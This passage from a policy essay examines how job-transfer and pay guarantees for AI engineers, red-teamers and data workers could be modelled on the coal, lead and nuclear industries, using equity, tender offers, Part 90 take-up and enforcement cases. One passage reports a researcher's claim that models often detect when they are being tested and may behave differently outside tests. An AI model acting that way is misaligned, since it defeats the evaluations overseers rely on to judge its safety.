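4. If she disagrees, she has two weeks to appeal to the board or an outside expert, and keeps the post until they decide.
5. If the company fixes the hazard, she can return to her old job. If it finds no hazard, she can still choose a permanent comparable post.

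The nuclear scheme has no equivalent of the last step. Without that step, she would lose her protection as soon as the company decided she was wrong, and would again have to choose between working on the run and losing her job.

The nuclear industry's trade association feared baseless complaints, and AI companies might too. An engineer who made a false report would be moved to other duties for at least a month, but she would have to put her reasons in writing, and colleagues would check them. The company could discipline someone who knowingly lied, as long as it didn't punish honest mistakes.

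The salary would cost the company little extra, since the engineer would still be working. The larger burdens would be the reviewer's time and the disruption to the engineer's old team, which might lose a specialist just before a deadline. These burdens would give managers a reason to pressure the reviewer, who works for the same company. The appeal therefore matters, although an appeal to the board would still be internal.

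### An analogy from coal: certification by an outside body

For an AI version of Part 90, a legislature would have to create or choose an independent panel of technical experts to do NIOSH's job. The panel would have no equivalent of an X-ray to examine, so the law would need to specify what the experts should look for.

A panel reviewing the worker's concern could ask whether a competent engineer with the same information as the worker might reasonably think the project dangerous, since proving that the hazard was real could take months. This threshold is low, but so is Part 90's. The panel could borrow from the lead standard by letting the worker and the company each choose one expert, with a third to settle any disagreement.

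Other provisions of Part 90 would transfer more easily. The panel would send its answer to the engineer, who would decide whether to move. If she chose to, the company would have 20 days to name an existing post at the same site. She would keep at least her old rate of pay and receive any raises for the new job, and the right would have no end date. The law would also need to protect her grade and share grants, which matter more to her than to a miner.

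In place of a dust limit, the law could define a suitable destination as a team whose work doesn't feed into the project the worker reported. This definition is reasonably clear for a single training run but much less so if she objects to a general-purpose model that half the company works on.

An outside panel would be better placed than a manager to reject weak claims, so abuse is a smaller worry than confidentiality. The panel's experts would need to see network plans and test results that the company regards as trade secrets, and many people qualified to judge them probably work for its competitors or hope to. A levy on frontier developers could pay for the panel. If a small developer had no other technical post to offer, the law would have to allow paid leave or help from an industry fund.

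Certification alone wouldn't make the company fix anything, so the law would also have to require an investigation once the panel found a concern reasonable.

### The designs compared

"Not stated" means that the public description of a design leaves the point open.

| Design and status | Trigger | Certifier | Destination | What the worker keeps | Duration and return | Who pays | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
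| Internal job market (Microsoft, 2018) | Wish to move, for any reason | None | Any open job the worker can get | Not stated | Not stated | Employer | None promised |
| Right to abstain (DeepMind staff demand, 2026) | Conflict with personal moral or ethical standards | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Conscience protection (Barth's proposal) | Religious or moral objection | Not stated | Not stated | Protection from penalties | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
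| Pause benefits (proposed in an essay) | Company pauses development | Company | Other projects or paid leave | Pay | Possibly several years | Employer | Not applicable |
| Paid exit (hypothetical) | Objection and resignation | Employer | Outside the company | Fixed sum and some shares | Permanent | Employer | Only if added |
| Industry fund (hypothetical) | No suitable post at the worker's employer | Fund | Paid leave or work elsewhere | Salary | Until a suitable post opens | All frontier developers | Only if added |
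| Holding period (analogy with nuclear power) | Written safety report and request | Company reviewer, then appeal | Comparable post | Salary, grade and vesting | Until decision, then a choice of posts | Employer | Required |
| Outside certification (analogy with Part 90) | Concern that experts find reasonable | Independent panel | Existing post away from the project | At least the old pay, grade and share grants | No end date | Employer, with a levy for the panel | Needs a separate duty |

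### The engineer under three designs

Suppose DeepMind's staff win their right to abstain, negotiators add a guarantee of pay, and the engineer works there. She tells her manager that the run violates her ethical standards and stops work on it the same day. If the clause doesn't specify her new duties, he could assign her to write documentation. Nobody has to examine the isolation, and a colleague who knows less about the network may take over her part of the run.

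Under the holding period, the worker files her report on a Monday and is working for another team by Wednesday. After three weeks, the reviewer finds a route from the training system to the internet, the team closes it, and she goes back. If the reviewer instead finds the isolation adequate and she still disagrees, she appeals and, if she loses, takes the permanent post. The scheme doesn't stop the training run, so if the run was due to start after ten days, the reviewer's answer comes too late to prevent an accident at the start.

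Under outside certification, the worker sends her evidence to a panel of experts. They take six weeks to decide because the company disputes what they are allowed to see. Until they decide, she has no right to leave the run, so she has to keep working on it or refuse without protection. If they find her concern reasonable, she gets a comparable post for as long as she wants it, even if the run later finishes without incident.

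The two borrowed designs could work together. The holding period would get her off the run within days, and the panel could hear her appeal if she didn't trust the company's own review.

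## How AI researchers and engineers differ from manual workers

Congress and OSHA wrote the coal and lead pay guarantees with hourly workers who breathe in the hazard in mind. The situation of an AI researcher or engineer differs in who bears the hazard, how it can be measured, what pay consists of, which other jobs are open, and the non-monetary losses from a transfer. Pay is probably the most important difference for anyone drafting a guarantee, because a promise of "the same pay" that would satisfy most miners could cost an engineer more than half her income.

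### Who bears the hazard

When a miner moves to a less dusty job under Part 90, he breathes less dust. Another miner may take over his old job, but the replacement will usually have healthier lungs. The transfer therefore prevents some harm even if the operator changes nothing else about the mine.

Transferring the engineer doesn't remove the danger to the public. If the training run is badly isolated and the model reaches outside systems, it can do the same damage whether she is on the team or building software for smaller models, though her absence might affect how carefully the team works. A regulator therefore couldn't defend her transfer as protection for her own health, as OSHA did for the lead worker.

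An AI worker who raises a safety concern is also a member of the public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Someone who holds that view is in as much danger on another team, or in another profession, as on the project they left.

### How anyone can measure it

A colleague can check part of the engineer's concern, namely whether the training system has a route to the internet. But competent people may disagree about how likely the model is to use that route and how much damage it would do, because these are forecasts.

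Coxon's concern is even harder to measure. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners. A panel of engineers could not certify that prediction in the way that NIOSH can certify what an X-ray shows.

He also said that models now often detect when they are being tested, which weakens evaluations, the industry's main way of measuring danger. The amount of lead in a blood sample doesn't depend on why the sample was taken, but a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. The engineer and her manager could therefore reasonably disagree about what a reassuring test result means.

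### Testers whom the work can harm

Some AI workers do face the hazard themselves. Red-teamers test a model by trying to make it produce harmful material, often by posing as a malicious user. Content reviewers look at violent or sexual material, sometimes for whole shifts.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teamers who report nightmares, intrusive thoughts, persistent guilt and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. It argues that role-play adds to the harm because red-teamers help create the disturbing material, while reviewers mostly look at it. Much of the evidence for this argument comes from other settings, including studies of soldiers and slaughterhouse workers. The paper also cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew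 wasn't real. Red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about the tasks, so the harm isn't universal.

The evidence about social media content moderators is more direct. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators that found moderate to severe persistent distress in 93.1% of them. Those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. A survey can't prove that the material caused the distress, but this is the pattern one would expect if it did.

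Advice for journalists who handle traumatic images compares the images to radiation, because the harm is "dose-dependent", and recommends that people track their reactions and limit their exposure. But nobody has established a number of images per day equivalent to 60 micrograms of lead in the blood.

Still, the medical model fits these workers much better than it fits the engineer. A rule modelled on the lead standard's doctor-ordered removals could work like this:

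1. A doctor or psychologist from outside the testing team finds that the work is harming the tester.
2. The company moves her to testing that doesn't involve disturbing material, such as checking whether a model writes secure code.
3. She keeps her earnings and can go back when the doctor agrees that it is safe.

The comparison between red-teamers and manual workers is an analogy, and Pendse and colleagues don't propose moving red-teamers to other duties without loss of pay. They recommend debriefings, support from other testers and better access to mental health care, and suggest that managers give each red-teamer a variety of projects. Variety would reduce the amount of disturbing material each tester sees, but the manager would still decide when a tester had seen enough.

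Any such rule would also need strict confidentiality. Many moderators were uneasy about talking to company counsellors because they feared their employer would find out. They have much the same reason to hide symptoms as a lead worker with stomach pain.

### Nine years of argument over "earnings"

Even among hourly workers, it took years of litigation to settle what the lead standard means by "earnings".

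Simpson Butler worked at St. Joe Resources' zinc smelter in Pennsylvania. The smelter exposed some of its workers to lead, so the lead standard applied. Butler started as a labourer and won the better job of weighman in April 1981. In July the company moved him back to labouring because of the lead in his blood.

OSHRC's *St. Joe Resources Company*, a set of decisions by the independent tribunal for OSHA cases, shows how Butler's weekly pay fell after he was moved from his job as a weighman, even though his hourly rate stayed the same. The company paid him the weighman's base rate for a 40-hour week. But weighmen also earned time and a half for scheduled Sunday and sixth-day shifts, and extra for evenings and nights. Butler had also worked 45 hours of voluntary overtime in his 16 weeks in the job.

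In 1986 the tribunal sided with St. Joe and two other metals companies, holding that the regular rate for 40 hours was enough. It noted that a federal court had interpreted the coal miners' rule similarly in 1978, so that a miner who transfers keeps his old daily rate, even if he would have earned more by staying.

A federal appeals court reversed the tribunal's decision in 1987. It held that the lead standard should leave a removed worker with no economic loss, so "earnings" included scheduled overtime, night-shift payments, production bonuses and paid lunch breaks. In 1989 the tribunal upheld the citation against St. Joe and set a penalty of $60. Its two members disagreed about whether they could order back pay, so Butler still had no order for it. The Fifth Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. St. Joe Resources* settled that question in 1990, and that December the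 tribunal sent the case to a judge to calculate the back pay.

The first judge had left voluntary overtime out of Butler's back pay because nobody could know how much he would have worked. One member of the tribunal thought that his record and the overtime available during his removal allowed a reasonable estimate. An AI company could similarly argue that nobody can know what an engineer would have received in bonuses and shares, and the engineer could respond by pointing to what she had received in earlier years.

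### Shares, tender offers and bonuses

An AI engineer is usually paid in salary, bonuses and equity. The salary works like anyone else's. Bonuses are extra cash for joining, for a good year or for finishing a project. Equity means shares in the company or a right to receive them.

A company typically grants a block of shares that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Often no shares vest for the first six or twelve months, so an employee who leaves during that time gets none.

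Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell because there is no public market for them. Employees mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges or permits a sale of staff shares to investors. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes one such sale at OpenAI. SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares at $210 each from about 400 current and former employees. Nobody could sell more than $10 million, and only people who had received their share units more than two years earlier could take part. By August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI's current and former staff were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares.

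A planned share sale can also fall through. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, while a tender offer was in its final stages. Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price. Altman returned, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported in February that the delayed sale had gone through.

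Equity gives a private AI company more leverage over its staff than salary alone would. Sayidali and colleagues call equity at these companies "both the paycheck and the leash". Such a company may be able to stop an employee from selling shares she earned three years ago, whereas a mine operator that wants to punish a miner can cut his future wages but can't easily take back the money he earned last year.

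### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

OpenAI used this leverage in its exit agreements. Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability, and he risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper's report for Vox, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who signed could still lose all their vested equity if they later broke these terms.

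Another former employee declined to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his shares and warned instead that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept the shares but lost the main way of selling them.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's post on X responding to Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said he hadn't known about the terms. Business Insider reported that Vox then published April 2023 documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company sweeping power over the equity.

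The next day, OpenAI apologised and promised to leave vested shares alone. It also released former staff from the clause and said it would take it out of its standard exit papers. According to NBC Los Angeles, the only exception was where the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign. The threat could silence people even though OpenAI says it never acted on it.

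A right to reassignment would not have helped him, because he wanted to leave. But a company could use the same methods on an engineer who stays. It could move the engineer to another team at full salary and then announce that only staff on its main projects may sell shares this year.

### What has changed since

In June 2024 OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers. Its earlier rules had made it harder for former employees to sell and had penalised those who joined competitors.

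The sale to SoftBank that December still favoured current staff, who could each sell up to the full $10 million. If people offered more shares than SoftBank had money to buy, former employees were sure of selling only $2 million. An engineer with $6 million of eligible shares could have sold them all after moving to another team, because she would still be a current employee. If she had resigned, she might have had to keep $4 million of them until a later sale, so reassignment would have been worth a lot more to her than the salary alone.

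OpenAI has also abolished the initial wait for shares to vest, after first cutting it from twelve months to six, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The company wanted new hires to take more risks without worrying that they would be laid off before receiving any shares. The change also helps workers who raise safety objections, though that doesn't seem to have been the reason for it. If a new engineer's shares vest monthly at $700,000 a year and she resigns over a hazard after five months, she now leaves with about $290,000 in shares. Under the six-month wait, she would have left with none.

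Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares this way. He told Axios that Anthropic staff must stay six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could probably afford the loss better than most new hires.

Anthropic (2026) has since gone public, completing the sale of its shares at $83 each on 20 November. Its staff no longer need a tender offer to sell, but they can't sell all their shares at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must commit to each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the sale. The restrictions cover former employees and consultants as well as current staff, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*,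 so leaving doesn't seem to make anyone wait longer to sell.

Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026) reports that about 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in shares. That averages about $44 million each, but early joiners hold far more than recent ones. 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper's account of CNN's reporting, quotes the head of a firm that tracks private shares, who thought the prospect of this money had deterred people from leaving. An employee who can now sell $10 million of shares may be able to refuse work without any guarantee of pay, but a colleague who joined this autumn has little to sell and a great deal still to vest.

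### Three versions of "the same pay"

The figures in this example are invented. The engineer works for a private developer, earns a salary of $300,000 and has shares worth $700,000 vesting each year. She also owns $1.4 million of shares that vested earlier, and she is eligible to sell them in the company's next tender offer. She reports that the training run is badly isolated and moves to another team. The company could promise her any of the following:

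| Guarantee | Salary in the next year | Shares that vest in the next year | Shares she can sell in the next tender offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $300,000 | No promise | No promise |
| Salary and vesting | $300,000 | $700,000 | No promise |
| Salary, vesting and tender offers | $300,000 | $700,000 | Up to $1.4 million |

If the company guarantees only an engineer's salary, it can claim that her pay is the same even if she loses 70% of her income. Shares usually continue to vest for as long as someone is employed, so a transfer wouldn't normally interrupt vesting. But that depends on the terms of her share agreement, and some agreements may give the company more discretion than she realises.

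A reassigned AI worker might still earn $1 million a year in salary and vesting shares but be able to spend only $300,000 of it. If the company leaves her out of the tender offer and the share price halves before the next one, her older shares lose $700,000 in value, whereas her former teammates sold theirs before the drop.

The broadest guarantee lets her sell on the same terms as those teammates. It can't ensure a sale or a good price, but she would face the same risks as everyone else.

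None of the three promises covers new share grants. Suppose her current grant has two years left, and when her old teammates' grants run out, the company gives them another of the same size but gives her no new grant. Over four years, each of them earns $4 million and she earns $2.6 million, even though the company has kept all three promises. The lead standard's formula would cover this gap if it applied to shares, because it follows what the old job would be paying now, but Part 90's formula would not.

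The guarantee should also specify a number of shares rather than their value in dollars. If the share price doubled, a transferred researcher who had been promised $700,000 a year in shares would receive half as much as each of her former teammates.

Suppose everyone on a training run gets a $100,000 bonus when it finishes. The company might fairly ask why a researcher who was moved off the run should be paid for the completion of work she called dangerous. But the appeals court counted production bonuses as earnings for workers removed from lead exposure, even though they were no longer producing anything. A compromise would be to pay her average bonus from the past few years, which wouldn't depend on whether this run succeeds.

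A public company doesn't need to make the promise on tender offers, but an engineer there who knows about a serious hazard that the company hasn't disclosed may have inside information. It could then be illegal for her to sell her shares before the hazard becomes public.

### Which other jobs are open

Senior AI researchers can find other work more easily than almost anyone. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes companies offering top researchers cash packages of up to seven figures. Google and Meta have also offered shares that vest unusually fast, sometimes within months. Meta's largest offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

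Even an accusation of misconduct may not stop an AI researcher from being hired elsewhere. In January 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines dismissed one of its founders, reportedly telling staff that the reason was "unethical conduct". OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him, and told its staff that it did not share the concern.

A researcher whom other companies want to hire can threaten to leave, and her employer may agree to a transfer just to keep her. She may get better terms by asking than a miner gets from Part 90. But this bargaining power belongs to individuals, and it depends on companies continuing to compete for them. It is weakest for junior staff and for anyone whose skills are no longer in demand.

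Even people in demand may find it hard to leave:

- A foreign engineer may need her employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. In the United States, someone on a common skilled-worker visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A transfer within the company would keep her sponsored, although a big change of duties may require a new filing.
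- Few companies train frontier models. If the engineer objects to how her employer isolates its training runs, she may find the same practice at its rivals. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned.
- Confidentiality agreements may prevent her from telling a new employer what she worked on or why she left. A miner can describe his last job to anyone.
- Some employers may avoid a person who has publicly criticised the industry. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, so any future employer will know about it.

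A transfer avoids most of these problems because the worker doesn't have to look for a new employer. Transfers are therefore most useful to people who can't easily leave, such as an engineer on a work visa. A well-known researcher with several job offers may need the guarantee less, though she would have more influence if she joined others in asking for it.

### What a transfer costs besides money

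A miner who transfers may lose the company of his crew and some of the pride he took in a skilled job, but he breathes less dust, which may slow his lung disease. An AI engineer who transfers can lose more, and she gets no comparable benefit to her health.

For a reassigned researcher, the most serious loss is probably access to computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes large numbers of specialised chips. Kahn and Goldman suggest that a shortage of chips is one reason start-ups struggle to keep their staff. A researcher who moves from a frontier team to an internal software team may also lack chips, even at the same company, because the company decides which projects get them.

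A reassigned researcher may also lose the chance to publish. Researchers prove their ability to people outside the company through papers and well-known models. After two years of internal documentation, she could have the same salary and grade but nothing recent to show another employer. Two years is also a long time to be away from the main work because the field changes so fast.

AI researchers' jobs can change a great deal without anyone being dismissed, as happened at OpenAI. In 2023, the company formed its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years. In May 2024, days after both of the team's leaders announced that they were leaving, OpenAI disbanded it and began moving some of its members to other teams, NBC Los Angeles reported. Those researchers may well have kept their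 full pay, but they no longer had a team dedicated to the problem they had joined to work on, or its promised share of computing power.

The researchers hadn't asked for this as a way to escape a hazard, so it was a reorganisation, not a protective transfer. It is still a reason for a guarantee to cover more than money. An agreement could promise a minimum share of computing time, continued access to models at the same level, and credit on any paper or model the engineer had already contributed to. She may have to give up some access to the disputed project, since the point of the move is to leave it, but she should keep her access to everything else.

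### Contractors and data workers

The people who label data, review disturbing content and do some of the red-teaming are closer to manual workers than to senior researchers. They face the psychological hazard themselves, and the harm seems to grow with exposure. Many are contractors who work by the project, have no shares to vest and are unlikely to get a better offer from a rival company.

Pendse and colleagues report that many content moderators and red-teamers lack the health benefits of full-time staff. One moderator had to ask full-time employees at the company for money to see her psychiatrist. Confidentiality agreements also make it risky for these workers to discuss their conditions publicly or organise. A miner is better off in some ways, because he has a statutory right to transfer and the company that runs the mine owes him his pay. Butler also had the United Steelworkers, which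 fought over lead workers' earnings for nine years.

The comparison with miners best fits contractors who depend on this work and do it every day, but a biologist who spends a week testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon may have a well-paid job elsewhere.

For them, St. Joe's dispute with Butler is a better guide than anything about equity. Suppose a contractor earns $28 an hour for reviewing images, plus $4 an hour for violent material, and works 40 hours a week. She stops on her psychologist's advice and moves to checking ordinary text, which pays $22 an hour. Without a guarantee, her weekly pay falls from $1,280 to $880. A guarantee of her basic rate would give her $1,120, and a guarantee of her earnings would keep her at $1,280. The court counted Butler's night-shift payments as earnings even though he no longer worked nights, which would weaken any argument the company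 could make that the extra $4 paid for an exposure that has ended.

A contractor whose project ends on Friday has no pay to protect the following week, so a guarantee would need to set a minimum period. It could, for example, entitle her to her average earnings over the previous three months until she recovers, up to a limit. The law would also have to specify who pays. If an agency employs her, the agency may have no other work to offer, while the AI company, which chose the images she reviewed, can ask for somebody else. Making the two companies jointly responsible would stop each from sending her to the other.

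## How take-up and enforcement decide what a guarantee is worth

A guarantee that fully specifies how shares and overtime are treated can still do workers little good if they don't use it or their employer doesn't honour it. The best evidence on use comes from coal mining, where two federal agencies keep records that can be used to compare the miners who could claim the Part 90 option with those who did.

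### How many miners use Part 90

In *Coal miner participation in a job transfer program* (2018), Reynolds, Halldin and colleagues matched those two sets of records. NIOSH's X-ray files contained 3,547 working miners who had shown signs of black lung between 1981 and September 2016. MSHA's data covered miners who claimed the option between 1986 and November 2016. Only 509 of the 3,547, or 14.4%, had claimed it.

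Miners with severe disease used the right somewhat more often than the rest (18.9% compared with 13.5%, calculated from the paper's counts). Use varied more by state. Nearly a third of eligible miners in Utah and Colorado claimed the option, compared with 9.8% in Kentucky and 8.9% in Virginia. The share was 13.1% across Central Appalachia (defined here as Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia) and 17.3% in the rest of the country.

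Miners in Central Appalachia also need the right most. *Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners* (Myers, Blackley and colleagues, 2026) found pneumoconiosis in 8.4% of screened underground miners there and 1.5% elsewhere. Longer careers explain part of the gap, but after adjusting for years underground, the disease was still almost four times as common there.

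Half of the miners who claimed the option did so within 63 days of NIOSH's finding. The right doesn't expire, and the longest wait was almost 30 years.

The 14.4% figure probably understates take-up, for two reasons. The MSHA data start in 1986, so a miner whose X-ray showed disease in 1981 and who claimed the option in 1983 would apparently count as a non-user. Miners who became eligible in 2016 had only months to decide. The records also don't show whether a miner who didn't claim was afraid to, already worked in clean air, or retired a month after the letter came. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for the true figure to exceed 50%.

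Two reports from the 1980s put take-up at 19% and 23%. They gave few details of their methods, so the lower figure doesn't prove that take-up has declined.

In 1980 MSHA strengthened the protections for miners' job security, hours, wages and work assignments, partly because it was worried that too few miners were transferring. *Pneumoconiosis progression patterns in US coal miner participants* (Hall, Blackley and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the agency also considered making the transfer compulsory, as it is for lead workers. It decided against this but promised to monitor participation for three years and reconsider if the numbers didn't rise substantially. It never reconsidered, and participation has stayed roughly the same, though the stronger protections may have kept it from falling further.

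The latest counts are more encouraging. According to MSHA's *Another year prioritizing miners' safety and health and mining communities*, 57 miners claimed the option for the first time in 2023 and 2024, up from 10 in the two years before. The agency had been campaigning to reduce barriers to claiming. It doesn't say how many miners were eligible, so we can't calculate take-up, and the pandemic may have reduced claims in 2021 and 2022. Still, 57 in two years is a higher rate than the 1986–2016 average of about 16 a year, even though the industry is now much smaller.

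### Whether the transfer helped those who used it

In a 2020 paper, Hall and colleagues found 513 miners who had used the option and had at least one X-ray on file. Only 149 of them had the X-rays needed to compare their lungs before and after they used it. The disease had worsened in 48 of the 149, or 32%.

The miners who got worse had been sicker to begin with. On a scale from 0 to 12, they averaged 3.5 on the last X-ray before claiming, while the others averaged 2.4. Of the 123 miners who claimed before their disease reached the severe grade, five later developed progressive massive fibrosis, the worst form of black lung. Nine miners in the study already had it when they claimed.

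Hall and colleagues conclude that the system seems to work when miners use it early. That is plausible, since dust causes the disease, but their data can't establish it because the study had no comparison group of eligible miners who stayed in dusty jobs. Faint scarring often changes little over a few years wherever a miner works, so the early claimants might have done better than the late ones even if the transfer had no effect.

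The measurements are also noisy. In 79 of the 149 miners, the disease appeared to improve, even though the scarring doesn't heal. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of grading faint marks and to different readers grading the same lungs differently. Some of the apparent worsening could have the same causes. But black lung can progress for years after exposure ends, so some of the miners who seemed stable will probably get worse.

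### Why so few claim it

In the 1980s, NIOSH and MSHA began a survey of working miners to find out why so few were transferring. Reynolds and colleagues know of no published results. Two commentators of that decade, J. M. Hoffman and E. A. Spieler, suggested most of the possible reasons, and the evidence for those reasons is uneven.

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because NIOSH writes to each miner it finds eligible and encloses the form. Hall and colleagues describe miners as "broadly aware" of the programme, although they don't cite a survey. But a miner can misunderstand or disbelieve the letter, and Hoffman and Spieler both thought that many miners were confused about the terms. The jump in claims during MSHA's campaign suggests that information and practical help matter, though the evidence would be stronger if the agency had published the number of eligible miners.

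Writers have cited fear of reprisal for decades. Hoffman listed it in 1986, Spieler wrote in 1989 that miners were reluctant to draw attention to themselves, and more recent research on Appalachia mentions privacy and fear of losing one's job. The fear is reasonable, because claiming the option reveals to the operator that the miner is ill. How many miners it stops is unknown, and Reynolds and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

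Some miners apparently think a transfer won't help. They may distrust the operator's dust readings or know a man who transferred and got worse anyway. A third of the transferred miners with follow-up data in the progression study did get worse, which gives this view some support. A miner with advanced disease and two years to retirement might reasonably decide the move isn't worth the trouble.

A shortage of suitable jobs would fit the regional pattern. Hoffman mentioned downturns in the industry, and Spieler pointed to a conflict between Part 90 and the seniority systems miners use to bid for jobs. A miner who takes a clean job that a more senior colleague has been waiting for will be unpopular. Mines in Utah and Colorado tend to be larger than those in eastern Kentucky, so they may have more jobs to move miners into. But regions also differ in their unions, their local economies and the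 age of their miners, and nobody has separated these influences.

Late diagnosis has the most evidence behind it, but it explains something slightly different. All new miners are supposed to have an X-ray when they start work. *Submission of mandatory respiratory health examinations among US coal miners* (Hall, Reynolds and colleagues, 2023) found that only 43.9% of the 115,093 miners who took part in the screening programme at some point had received that first X-ray. Later X-rays are voluntary, and between 20% and 40% of miners have taken part in recent years. WPSU's *Appalachia's black lung rates highest in nearly 50 years* (2026) reports that NIOSH screened just 280 long-serving underground miners in Central Appalachia in five years, and that 91 of them had black lung.

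Many miners are therefore diagnosed late or never. From 2006 to 2018, the government awarded total-disability benefits to 10,019 retired coal miners, six times the number of working miners it offered a transfer in the same period. Late diagnosis mainly stops miners from becoming eligible at all and makes the transfer less useful to those who do. It doesn't explain why miners who have the letter don't use it. If anything, it should slightly raise take-up among them, because sicker miners claim more often.

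### What this means for counting AI workers

The miner gets a letter without having asked for anything beyond a free X-ray. If an AI engineer had to report a hazard to qualify for a transfer, she would have to start the process herself by making a written accusation against a project that her manager supports. Any reluctance to draw attention to herself would therefore affect her earlier than it affects the miner, before she became entitled to anything.

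This also makes take-up hard to measure. Suppose 40 engineers at a company have serious concerns, five file reports and ask to move, and the company moves all five. It could truthfully say that every entitled worker had used the guarantee. The figures would leave out the 35 who said nothing, though they are most like the sick miner who never had an X-ray. To find them, the company would have to survey its staff anonymously, asking whether they had ever had a concern they didn't report, whether they knew about the guarantee, and whether they trusted it.

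Individual cases suggest that some workers wouldn't believe a guarantee. The four signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. They are a tiny group and not a random sample, but they cared enough about the subject to sign and still didn't want their employer to know.

### When the certifier stops working

A miner cannot claim the Part 90 option until NIOSH has found signs of disease. In the spring of 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIOSH's parent department, put the staff who ran the programme on leave and gave them termination notices. The law had not changed, so miners still had a right to cleaner air on paper.

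Harry Wiley, an electrician who had worked in coal mines for 38 years, learned in November 2024 that he had early-stage black lung. He applied to NIOSH for a transfer but got no answer, so he kept working underground, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Chop Enforcement Staff and Halt Rules Meant To Curb Black Lung*. On 7 April 2025 he sued the department in federal court in West Virginia on behalf of himself and other miners.

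At a hearing on 7 May, the government's lawyer argued that the work would resume under the planned Administration for a Healthy America. His evidence was a press release and a fact sheet. The journalist Curtis Tate reported that neither document mentioned the miners' screening programme, and that several witnesses testified they had seen no sign of a plan to restart it.

Judge Irene Berger ruled for Wiley six days later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wiley v. Kennedy*, she found that the cuts had in effect shut down the programme, although the law requires the department to screen miners and issue Part 90 findings. Her preliminary injunction ordered the department to restore the staff and keep the services running without interruption. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she thought it "difficult to imagine a clearer case of irreparable harm", because staying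 in a dusty job could shorten the time Wiley had left to walk and breathe unaided.

The day after the ruling, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the administration would reverse 328 dismissals at NIOSH. Other staff waited much longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Notice of Factual Developments Relevant to Plaintiffs' Claims* (2026), filed in a related case, states that the health department withdrew all the remaining layoff notices on 13 January 2026. Later that month both sides in Wiley's case asked the judge to pause it, and she did on 28 January. The docket showed no further ruling when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated it in April, so the court had issued a preliminary injunction but no final decision.

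Wiley got his order 36 days after filing, which is quick for litigation. It helped that the statute plainly required the work and that nobody seriously disputed the medical diagnosis. An AI engineer whose certifier had closed would have a weaker case on both counts, at least under laws like those now in force.

Perkins and colleagues also describe understaffing at MSHA, which inspects the mines, and cuts at FMSHRC, which hears the disputes. A miner may need NIOSH to find him eligible, MSHA to check the dust in the new job, and FMSHRC to hear his case if the operator cuts his pay.

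An outside panel for AI companies would be exposed to the same risk. A government that wanted faster AI development could weaken the guarantee without repealing it, by leaving the panel's seats empty. Legislators could reduce this risk by writing a default into the law. If the panel hadn't answered within, say, 20 days, the company would have to move the worker until the panel did. The company would then bear some of the burden of delay, which under Part 90 falls only on the miner. The default would also stop a company from stalling by arguing over which documents the experts may see.

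### Whether employers honour the right

An employer can dispute a right even when its wording seems clear. Leonard Edwards's mine operator and St. Joe Resources both did so over protected pay, and their final penalties were $78 and $60.

Penalties of that size don't deter anybody, so the employer's decision depends on how much it expects to pay the worker. Suppose that moving an engineer would cost a company $50,000 in delays. If one in five of the workers it refuses brings a complaint, and half of those win, each refusal has a one in ten chance of leading to an award. The average award would have to exceed $500,000 before refusing became more expensive than moving the engineer. (These numbers are invented and exclude legal fees and the cost of bad publicity.) A law can make refusing more expensive by raising awards, making complaints easier to bring, or letting a regulator act without a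 complaint.

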